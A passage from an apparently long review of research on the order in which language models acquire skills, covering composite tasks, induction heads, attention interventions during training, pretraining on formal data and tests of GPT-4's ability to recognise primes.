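Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early in all the models. Changing the case of letters came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, followed by a long tail of harder tasks. To compare two models, Liu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between their orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs. (The text mentions nine models, but the table behind this figure has ten.)

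Model size seems to affect the order in which models acquire skills at least as much as training data does. The order in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 correlated at 0.92 with the order in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, but at only 0.72 with the order in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

Part of this agreement may reflect which tasks the models learn at all rather than the order in which they learn them. Suppose two models fail the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Because the 30 failed tasks tie for last place in both orders, the rank correlation is still about 0.69. If they instead fail the same 45 tasks, the correlation is about 0.86. Small models fail many of the same tasks, which could explain some of their similarity to one another.

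The agreement was much weaker when the researchers used a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on the task. These are the results for 36 pairs of models:

| Definition of acquisition | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
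| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relative threshold measures different things in weak and strong models. A model that never gets more than 4% on a task reaches half of its best score at 2%, which may be a few lucky answers early in training. A strong model reaches half of its best score only when it can do a good part of the task. The results for individual pairs of models fit this explanation. For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, which differ greatly in size, the correlation drops from 0.72 with a threshold of 50% accuracy to 0.09 with a threshold of half the best score. For Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, it drops only from 0.91 to 0.87.

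A relative threshold also removes most of the tie for last place, because a model passes it on any task where it scores above zero. Some of the drop may therefore occur because fewer shared failures count as agreement. The two small Pythia models evidently learn tasks in a similar order, but the evidence for models of very different strength is much weaker than a mean of 0.81 suggests.

### Composites that came before their parts

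In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in 3 before both. The paper doesn't define these cases, even in its appendices. Since 76 is twice the number of composites, each case might be a pair of a composite and one component, but then a composite could not come before "both". The method section describes counting every combination of composite, component and model, which would give several hundred cases. So composites usually appeared no earlier than their components, but we can't tell from these figures how often this held in any one model.

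If three tasks were acquired in random order without ties, a given one would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases. The observed count of 54 is far higher, but ties count in favour of the hypothesis, and there were probably many. Two tasks are tied if a model acquires them between the same two checkpoints or never acquires either. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, and scores on most of these stayed near zero throughout training. If a model also never learns to reverse an ordinary word, such a composite counts as "no earlier" than that component.

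Using the same 80% threshold for parts and composites also biases the results towards the expected order, in which the parts come first. By the product rule, a model that gets each of two parts right 85% of the time has passed the threshold on both, but gets only 72% of the composites right. It passes the threshold on the composite when both parts reach about 89%. The composite therefore passes later even if the model has nothing more to learn about combining the parts.

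By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't learn a composite skill before its parts if it really uses both parts and the tests are comparable. The test materials suggest several reasons for the exceptions.

All three cases in which models learned the composite before both components involved giving a first letter. The simple task uses whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", where the answer is "t". The composites use single words, such as AFGHANISTAN, where the answer is a lower-case "a". A model might be able to find the first letter of a word before it can infer from a few examples that the task is to give the first letter of a sentence. In that case, the "component" is harder than the skill the composite needs.

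Some composites also have shortcuts. The last letter of a reversed word is the first letter of the original, so a model can find it without reversing the word. A model can also find the first letter of a plural without forming the plural, because the singular usually begins with the same letter, as with "child" and "children".

Chance also affects the measured order because some tests are short. The test of capital letters has 26 items, one for each letter. A model whose true accuracy is 80% would typically score within about 8 points of that on 26 items, but within about 1 point on the 971 items of some composites. If accuracy on a component stays near the threshold for several checkpoints, chance may determine whether the component seems to be acquired before or after the composite.

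Under each of these explanations, a model can still have every skill that the composite task depends on. They also show that it is hard to test for a prerequisite skill with a separate task. For example, a model might fail to answer "Is 91 prime?" in the requested format but still correctly leave 91 out of a sum of primes.

### A partial replication

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used the same tasks to compare four models with 254 million parameters each. They trained all four on about 100 billion tokens of the same educational web text. One model started from scratch. Of the other three, one first trained on formal logic, one on bracket-matching languages and one on simple algorithms such as sorting. On 17 tasks, at least one of the four models reached 80% accuracy.

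The correlations between the orders in which the models acquired tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.77. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and the lowest is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers ran each model only once. The models also shared a design and their main training text, which makes this an easier test of stability than a comparison between model families.

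The logic-trained model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model trained from scratch to reach a mean accuracy of 80% on the 17 tasks. The two models still learned the tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.80, so the early training in logic evidently changed the speed of learning more than the order.

The list of 17 tasks also supports the explanations of the exceptions. It includes finding the last letter of a reversed word, the first letter of a plural and the first letter of a word in upper or lower case, but not reversing a word or finding the first letter of a sentence. So small models can apparently learn several of these composites while still failing a task that is supposedly one of their parts.

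### Predicting a learning curve from internal states

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's activations reveal which tasks it learns together. They built on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). When a prompt contains solved examples, such as several words with their opposites, a small number of attention heads carry a compact summary of the task, which Todd and colleagues call a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. Adding two function vectors together triggers a composite task to some extent.

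*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find the heads that carry the vector. Researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head carries information about the task that the model uses.

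For most of the models, Liu and colleagues used a simpler method, averaging the whole internal state of one layer at the end of the prompt over the prompts that the model answered correctly. They used selected heads only for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. A whole internal state may also contain information about the form of the answer, such as whether it is in capitals, so two tasks can have similar vectors without using the same computation.

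To predict the learning curve of a composite task, the researchers combined the curves of other tasks, giving weight to those with similar vectors. They measured the similarity of two vectors *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ as

*K*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) = exp(−‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ setting what counts as distant. The predicted accuracy at time *t* is a weighted sum, Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ(*t*), where *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the accuracy on task *j* at that time. The weights are *w* = (*K* + λ*I*)⁻¹*k*. Here *K* is the table of similarities among the other tasks, *k* lists their similarities to the composite, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. The weights stay the same throughout training.

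They did this for 26 composites, leaving out tasks whose scores barely changed. The predictions had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and an average error between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, R² was 0.99 for translating from French to English in capitals, but only 0.51 for translating from English to French in capitals.

The R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures how similar two curves are in shape, not in height. It is not very sensitive to how suddenly a curve rises. A straight line from 0 to 1 has an R² of 0.75 with a curve that stays at 0 for half of training and then jumps to 1. A value around 0.75 therefore doesn't mean the method can predict a sudden gain.

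The method can reconstruct when a model learned a composite task, even if no one tested the earlier checkpoints on it. To do so, it needs the learning curves of the other tasks and a model that already answers some of the composite task's prompts correctly, so it can't predict when a model that fails completely will succeed.

When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points, with increases in all nine models. They interpret this as a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite tasks share something that their components don't capture. For example, models may have to learn to pass the result of one step to the next. A model could then have every component skill and still fail at the composite task, which would matter for the missing-concept hypothesis. A later section examines this possibility.

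The larger error could also come from removing the tasks most similar to each composite, whether or not composites share a special difficulty. Without the other composites, French to English in capitals, for instance, loses Spanish to English in capitals. With the formula above, a composite that is far from all the remaining tasks gets small weights, which pull its predicted curve towards zero without changing its shape much. Consistent with this, the simple tasks predicted the heights of the curves badly but still predicted their shapes fairly well. The average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and in two models it rose.

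### Drawing a graph of skills

An earlier paper, *Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), proposed a graph of how a model's skills depend on one another, with an arrow from each skill to those it helps the model learn, or at least does not hinder. Chen and colleagues measured dependence by training models on different mixtures of data, whereas Liu and colleagues built it into their tasks and then observed the order in which models learned the skills.

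One test gave a model with 125 million parameters a chain of five variables, such as *a* = 1, *b* = not *a*, *c* = *b* and so on, with the clauses in scrambled order, and asked for the value of one variable. The model reached a given loss on the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on an even mixture of questions about the first three variables than when it trained only on questions about the third. Since only a third of the mixture concerned the third variable, the model needed about a fifth as many questions about it.

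But the skills that helped a model learn another skill weren't always the ones the task logically requires. To work out the fourth variable step by step, a model needs the third. Yet adding examples about the third variable made almost no difference to learning the fourth, while adding examples about the second helped. Similarly, in three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, although working out the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit.

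The number of arrows also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues estimated some graphs by training on one skill and checking whether the loss on the others fell. They found 3.9% of the possible arrows among sources of legal text and 97.4% among the types of instruction in the Alpaca data set. Because almost every type of instruction in Alpaca helps with every other, that graph is of little use for identifying prerequisites.

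A later project, *CurLL* (2025), drew a skill graph for a series of developmental stages by prompting a language model to identify which skills depend on which and to rate the strength of each dependency from 1 to 5. This takes much less compute than training on every combination, but the graph records a language model's predictions about the skills, not how networks learn them. *CurLL* reports some clear errors, such as an arrow from an English skill to a science skill at an earlier stage.

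### From order to dependence

Suppose a model reaches 80% accuracy at recognising primes after 200 billion tokens, and at adding up the primes in a list after 400 billion. Recognising primes could be a prerequisite for adding them up, or adding them up could simply be harder. Liu and colleagues found that models generally learned simple facts about the world, such as capitals, before arithmetic with several steps, even though the arithmetic doesn't depend on those facts.

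Finding the same order in many models doesn't show that the earlier skills are prerequisites for the later ones, because a task that is harder for one model is usually harder for others. Similar training data can also produce a similar order, since the order depends partly on how often each task appears, as Minniti and colleagues found with parities. If most web text contains many more plurals than plurals in capitals, models will tend to learn plurals first whether or not they need to. Liu and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, in which models trained on randomly ordered data learned mathematical skills in an order that correlated with the human curriculum. That correlation could reflect difficulty rather than prerequisites, because a curriculum also puts easy topics first.

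A better test would compare each composite task with unrelated simple tasks that are as hard as its components. If models learned capitalised verb forms after plain verb forms no more reliably than after an equally hard geography task, the order would reflect difficulty. Dependence would be more plausible if models learned the composite more reliably after its components than after the unrelated tasks, and learned it late when they learned a component late. Even then, something else that both the composite and the component require might cause the delay, so experiments that supply or remove a component are more informative.

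The order in which a model acquires skills is more useful as evidence against a prerequisite than for one. If a model reliably adds up the primes in new lists but still fails a fair test of telling primes from other numbers, it doesn't need that ability to do the sums. The exceptions above show that the main difficulty is making the test fair.

The missing-concept hypothesis also concerns differences between small and large models, and the order in which skills appear during a training run may not match their order across model sizes. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model learns to recognise primes after 100 billion tokens and to name currencies after 300 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model might also learn the currencies after 300 billion tokens but never learn to recognise primes, because it uses its limited capacity for something more common. Primes come first in the large model's training,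 but currencies come first if we rank the tasks by the smallest model that learns them. Huang and colleagues found that narrow networks could miss rare tasks however long they trained, so a late checkpoint of a small model is not equivalent to an early checkpoint of a large one. To find the order across sizes, researchers would have to train models of many sizes on the same data, using several seeds for each, and record the smallest size that learns each component and each composite.

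## Experiments that remove or supply a prerequisite

An experiment can show whether a later skill depends on an earlier one or is just harder to learn, which the order of learning alone can't show. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same text from the same seed, but prevent one from learning to tell primes from other numbers. Sums of primes are equally hard and equally common for both copies, so neither difficulty nor frequency can explain a difference between them. If the altered copy fails at sums of primes but does other sums normally, the sums of primes depend on the distinction. Testing other sums is essential because an intervention that damages the whole model will also impair its performance on sums of primes.

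The timing of an intervention also matters, since a model may need a part only while it is learning. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that removing a part from a finished model can mislead. Later layers may have adapted to a signal that no longer serves any purpose, and go wrong when it disappears. (The first author is not the Chen of *Skill-it!*.)

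### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during the training of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head may connect a verb with its object ("builds" and "nests"), and another may connect a noun with its adjective ("nests" and "ugly").

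The researchers trained BERT with three seeds and tested its grammar on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the correct sentence contains "these patients do respect themselves" and the other has "himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Attention between grammatically linked words rose sharply at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP score began to climb soon afterwards. Both changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics.

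To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

For each linked pair, the second term uses the highest weight that any head gives it. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, where GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models received brief further training:

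| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

When the penalty applied throughout training, neither the attention score nor the grammar score showed a clear turning point. The model scored 67% on BLiMP instead of 74%, but guessing gives 50%, so it kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues call the attention structure necessary for handling complex grammar, though they add that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The average BLiMP score supports the weaker claim that the structure helps.

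The penalty was not very specific either. It also raised the prediction loss and lowered the GLUE score, perhaps because a verb gives information about its object's meaning as well as its grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have affected something else closely tied to the attention structure. In their favour, grammar improved only after the structure had appeared, even when they changed when the structure appeared.

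Penalising the attention for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the model. After the penalty ended, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the final prediction loss was slightly lower. GLUE and BLiMP scores did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's, and after longer training the remaining advantage was no longer significant.

The researchers attribute this to competition between grammatical attention and another useful strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words. Models trained with the penalty began to improve through this other strategy at around 6,000 steps. Removing the penalty during that change produced the worst models on every measure, and models that kept the penalty longer never showed the sharp rise in grammatical attention. A model that lacks a prerequisite early in training may therefore learn a substitute that keeps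 it from acquiring the prerequisite later.

Comparing finished models would not have revealed these effects. Across 25 published BERT models that differed only in seed, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between grammatical attention and BLiMP scores, possibly because all 25 had enough grammatical attention. In the models rewarded for it, grammar began to improve before this attention structure had fully formed, which suggests that the structure only has to reach a certain strength.

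### Supplying the parts of an induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text, the head helps the model predict "B" when "A" appears again. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form in language models at around the same time as a sudden drop in the loss. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how they form in transformers with only two attention layers.

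Each training example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. If we write the characters as letters and the labels as digits, an example might be A 0 B 1 A, with the answer 0. The labels changed at random between examples, so memorising them did not help. With five possible labels, guessing gives 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% by choosing between the two labels it had been shown, stayed there for a while, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

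Singh and colleagues divide the solution into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. It copies the item there into the state of the current position, so that the state for "0" records that "A" came before it.
3. A second-layer head reads three things from the right parts of the states: the item to search for, the records to compare it with, and the labels to copy.
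4. It matches the final "A" to the position whose record says "A".
5. It copies the label at that position, "0", to the output.

To find out which of these steps caused the abrupt rise, the researchers "clamped" some of them. Throughout training, they replaced each clamped step's activations or attention patterns with those of a perfect version, so the network had to learn only the other steps.

| Steps supplied | Still to learn | What happened to the loss |
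|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 5, and reading the labels in step 3 | Looking back and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2 and 5, and reading the labels | Matching | A nearly smooth decline |
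| 1, 2 and 4, and the rest of step 3 | Copying the label | A smooth decline |

The plateau disappeared only when the network had just one thing left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the transition: looking back (steps 1 and 2), matching (step 4 and the part of step 3 that serves it) and copying (step 5 and the rest of step 3). Earlier work had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

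They explain the interaction with a toy problem in which a learner has to find three vectors from their product. A simpler version uses three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1. Under gradient training, *a* grows at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), and *b* and *c* follow the same rule. If all three start at 0.1, each grows very slowly because the other two are small. The product takes about 9.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and halfway through that time it is still only 0.006. With *c* fixed at 1 from the start, the product reaches 0.5 in 2.3 units. With *b* and *c* both fixed at 1, it takes 0.6 units and there is no plateau.

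In this toy problem, the multiplication affects the speed of learning as well as the result. All three parts are weak during the plateau and strengthen together, so the abrupt change does not require one last missing part, unlike in the missing-concept hypothesis.

The same interaction explains why tracking the parts during ordinary training can be misleading. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and supplied perfect matching to each, copying also seemed to appear abruptly. But when they supplied perfect matching throughout training, the network learned copying smoothly.

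Clamping also showed why the transition came later when the researchers used more characters or more labels. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and more labels did the reverse.

Removing parts from the finished network was less informative, because other parts could make up for the loss. With only the strongest of its eight second-layer heads switched on, the network solved 98% of the examples, yet removing that head lowered accuracy by only a percentage point or two. A removal experiment that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that the removed part was unused.

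These networks are tiny. The intervention that supplied steps 1 and 2 also made the task slightly easier than usual, because it kept the records from step 2 separate from the labels, whereas an ordinary network has to store both in the same state.

### Transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues tried to bring out an ability early in real language models. They used the small Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size, and four tasks: finishing a repeated string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary.

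For each run, the researchers found the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely answer to a given prompt, and compared it with the checkpoint before, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern with the one from the later model without changing any parameters. This changed which positions the head took information from, but not how it processed that information.

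The researchers ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They excluded heads whose only change was to give more weight to the first token, which is common in transformers and has no clear connection to the task. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together closed the gap between the two checkpoints. For the repeated string, two of the heads had patterns like those in an induction circuit, one attending to the previous token and one to the token to copy. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, replacing the patterns of these two heads alone recovered most of the improvement.

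This is unusually direct evidence that a model had everything it needed except certain attention patterns. It supports the more demanding half of the causal claim, which is that the weaker model's score would have jumped if it had the missing part. But the weaker model was the same model 1,000 steps earlier in a training run of 143,000 steps, so the experiment identifies only the last part to develop. It doesn't show whether a much earlier checkpoint or a smaller model would have benefited.

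The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used for the test, which favours a good result. A check with several prompts only partly eased this concern. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they found the top 16 heads for each of several repeated strings. Pairs of these sets shared on average 23% of their combined heads, compared with about 5% for sets chosen at random, but the figure varied from 7% to 46% between runs.

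The transplanted pattern also already includes the later model's selection of a name. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head attends mostly to "John" in the earlier model and mostly to "Mary", the answer, in the later model. Copying the later pattern makes the head attend to the right name in this sentence, but does not give the earlier model the ability to select the right name in another.

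### Removing a plateau by supplying the pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also made up tasks for which they knew it. In one, a single-layer transformer was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits, which amounts to 16 sparse parity problems at once. The loss fell in a series of jumps, and the network learned one output bit at each jump. In the case they examined, two attention heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating on the right inputs at the same moment as the jump.

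They then gave every head a bonus for attending to the correct positions. The plateaus vanished and the network learned almost immediately. The effect was larger when each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs. In that case, the network finished learning in under 1,000 steps with the bonus but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

The difficulty was finding the positions, not computing the parity. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. With 32 inputs, networks nearly always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single input or on all 32. When an output depends on all 32, there are no positions to search for, although the parity of 32 bits is no simpler to compute than the parity of 16.

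In another task, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells changes when each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the previous row. It had to infer from the preceding rows which of 256 rules applied. Plateaus were longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

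Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn such patterns sooner because they have more heads, any of which may learn the right one. In both tasks, adding heads lowered the final loss. For parity, even 128 heads of the smallest possible size worked well, but they learned much more slowly on the coloured cells, where heads also have to store information about the rule. The explanation fits the Pythia results, in which larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but those models also differ in depth and head size.

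### Training on formal data before language

Researchers can also supply a prerequisite by training a model on artificial data before ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues trained one of their four models from the comparison of learning orders on about 2.6 billion tokens of logical derivations. The model had to write the next step of each derivation, given the premises, a goal and the steps so far. The researchers then reset the parts of the model tied to its vocabulary, so that only the inner layers carried over to English.

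By the end of training on English, the logic-trained model averaged 87.4% on the 17 tasks. The model trained first on brackets scored 80.3%, the one trained first on algorithms 76.8%, and the one with no such training 77.3%. Since training on algorithms gave no benefit, extra training alone does not explain the gain from logic. The gain was clearest for word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, where the logic-trained model scored 5.5 to 6.7 points above the next best.

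The models differed little in other abilities. On BLiMP, all four reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens of English and then levelled off at similar scores. The logic-trained model's perplexity on new text was only about 1% lower than the ordinary model's, and the bracket-trained model did equally well.

Two details weaken the case for logic. First, one of the reading comprehension tests has only one question, and two of the composite tests have six each. If all 17 tasks count equally, that one question is worth 5.9 points of the average, compared with the logic-trained model's 7.1-point lead over the next best model. Second, the logical derivations could be up to 2,048 tokens long, while the examples for the other two models had at most 128, so the logic-trained model may have benefited from practice in using distant tokens rather than from logic.

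Baherwani and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 160-million-parameter models and four seeds. They first trained some models on bracket-matching languages or on patterns generated by cellular automata, then trained all the models on 10 billion tokens of web text.

| Ability | Effect of training on artificial data first |
|---|---|
| Completing a word that appeared earlier | Came earlier with both kinds of data, even counting the extra training |
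| Continuing a numbered list | No consistent effect |
| Naming the recipient | In the one seed shown, appeared only after training on cell patterns |
| Finishing a repeated string of numbers | Did not appear in any model |

The first result makes sense if the artificial data teaches a model to look back for matching symbols. But continuing a numbered list also depended on attention patterns in the Pythia models, and that ability did not reliably appear earlier. Baherwani and colleagues caution that four seeds are few when the timing varies so much between runs. The results show that something learned from formal data can speed up certain abilities, but neither study identifies which part of the early training carried over, so the prerequisite remains unknown.

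### Is an attention pattern a concept?

The induction circuit has some features of a concept. Singh and colleagues' networks applied it to characters they had never seen and to pairs of labels that had never appeared together. But it captures a relation between positions, namely that an item has occurred before, regardless of what the item is. Primality is a property of the number itself, so a model can attend to both digits of 91 and still have to work out that the number is composite.

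According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the computation that remains once a model has learned where to attend is "relatively trivial" in the tasks studied. For primality, most of the difficulty is in that remaining computation. The finding that attention patterns are the bottleneck for copying is therefore weak evidence about abilities that depend on a difficult calculation.

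Suppose a large model adding up the primes in 4, 7, 9, 11, 15 has an attention head that attends only to 7 and 11. If a researcher copied this attention pattern into a small model that can add, the small model might answer 18. It would have received information about which of these five numbers are prime, but not a rule for identifying other primes. The correct answer would also not show whether the small model lacked a representation of primality or had one that it did not use.

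An induction circuit also explains only part of how models use examples in a prompt, because it can only copy what is already there. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a problem that copying can't solve. Three tasks gave the same items different labels, and the network had to infer the task from four examples, then label an item that was not among them. Accuracy rose in three steps, to 30–40% when the network ignored the examples, about 75% when it used only their labels, and 100% when it combined each item with its label. In the last stage, it used a head much like the one that looks back in an induction circuit. This suggests that looking back one position is a component that several procedures can use, including the induction circuit. With more heads, the network's accuracy rose more smoothly, even though its circuits still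 changed abruptly.

Of the structures in these experiments, BERT's grammatical attention is the most like primality, because the category "object of a verb" applies to new sentences and does not depend on a fixed position or on repetition. Removing this structure also had the least complete effect, since the models kept most of their grammatical ability.

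## Testing for a concept by a model's answers

People outside an AI company usually can't retrain its models or look inside them, so they have to judge what a model knows from its answers. The best-known test of whether a model can recognise primes shows that these answers can easily mislead. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of a set of 500 primes, but by June the figure had fallen to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that some news reports declared ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

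### Five hundred primes

The figures came from the first version of *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023; a different Chen from those of the two earlier papers). All 500 numbers were prime. The set came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), where using only primes made sense because the researchers wanted to see whether a model that wrongly answered "No" would go on to invent factors. The set can't test whether a model recognises primes on its own, because a model would score 100% by always answering "Yes" and zero by always answering "No".

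Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way between its two versions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default answers had changed. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that later fine-tuning data might have contained more composites.

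Chen and colleagues then revised their test, adding 500 composites drawn at random from the same range. On the revised test, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March GPT-4 was therefore clearly not giving the same answer to every question.

The two results are compatible, because most random composites have a small factor and Narayanan and Kapoor's had none. These are the scores that some simple rules would get on each version of the test:

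| Rule | 500 primes only | With random composites | With composites that have no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "not prime" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Reject numbers ending in an even digit or 5 | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Reject multiples of 2, 3 and 5 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

A rule based only on the last digit would match the March GPT-4's 84%. The match could be a coincidence, but the sample answers fit such a rule. GPT-4 rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is a multiple of 5. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although the division is exact.

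For the prime 19,997, GPT-4 listed every prime from 3 to 139 and stated that none divides it, without doing any division. In a second answer to the same question, also printed by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 divided by each prime from 3 to 41 and got four of the twelve quotients slightly wrong. It then stated that it had checked every prime up to the square root, about 141, although it had left out 21 of them. Both answers counted as correct because 19,997 is prime.

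Chen and colleagues call this reasoning mostly sound with some arithmetic mistakes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the models only pretended to run the procedure. Either way, GPT-4 could state what a prime is and how to test for one. Its failure on the harder composites is therefore poor evidence that it lacked the concept, and its 97.6% accuracy on primes was also poor evidence that it could apply the concept.

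### Dividing by 2, 3 and 5

Shortcuts look especially good on small numbers. A model that labels a two-digit number prime whenever 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it will be right on 87 of the 90 two-digit numbers, failing only on 49, 77 and 91. Among the four-digit numbers, the same rule labels 2,400 as prime, but only 1,061 of them are. It is right on 85% of all 9,000 four-digit numbers, which is worse than the 88% a model would get by always answering "not prime". The rule does worse on larger numbers because primes are rarer and more of the composites have only prime factors larger than 5.

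A high score can be hard to interpret even when the test includes both primes and non-primes. The network in *Exploring Prime Number Classification* (2024) recognised over 99% of primes and 79% of non-primes. Checking only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 would correctly classify practically all the primes and about 80% of the non-primes up to a million. The network may have learned something quite different, but these percentages don't show that it learned more than this.

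The same difficulty affects less direct evidence. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that language models give to each integer when a user asks for a random number. If a model favoured primes in the range up to 100, this would be weak evidence that it distinguishes them, because a preference for primes would look almost the same as an aversion to multiples of 3. Apart from 1 and the multiples of 5, only 16 odd numbers in this range are not prime, and 13 of them are multiples of 3. Only the other three, again 49, 77 and 91, could separate the two explanations.

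### Learning one divisor at a time

Real networks learn rules of this kind. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two integers, each up to a million. For 160 and 120, the greatest common divisor is 40. The networks received each integer as a sequence of digits and had to learn from correct answers alone.

A network that computed the greatest common divisor of two integers written in decimal reached 84.7% accuracy on random pairs. Yet it could give only 13 of the possible answers from 1 to 100 correctly, all of them numbers with no prime factors other than 2 and 5. Accuracy was high because small divisors are common. The greatest common divisor of two random integers is *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²), so 61% of pairs have no common divisor above 1. In base 30, where the last digit shows whether a number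 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, accuracy rose to 94.7%, but the network could still give only 27 of the 100 answers correctly.

Charton found the rule by grouping the test pairs by their correct answer, without looking inside the networks. An overall score would not have revealed it. In base 10, the network answered 5 for nearly all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 15, and 1 for nearly all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 7. At each point in training, the network had a list of divisors and gave the largest one that divided both numbers.

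The list grew in steps. In base 1,000, one network had 13 correct answers after 84 rounds of 300,000 examples each, and its loss then stayed flat for about 100 rounds. After that, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 went from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. By round 220 it had nine new answers: 3 and its products with divisors already on the list, such as 6, 15 and 75. Learning one new distinction made several answers possible, much as learning primality would in the running example.

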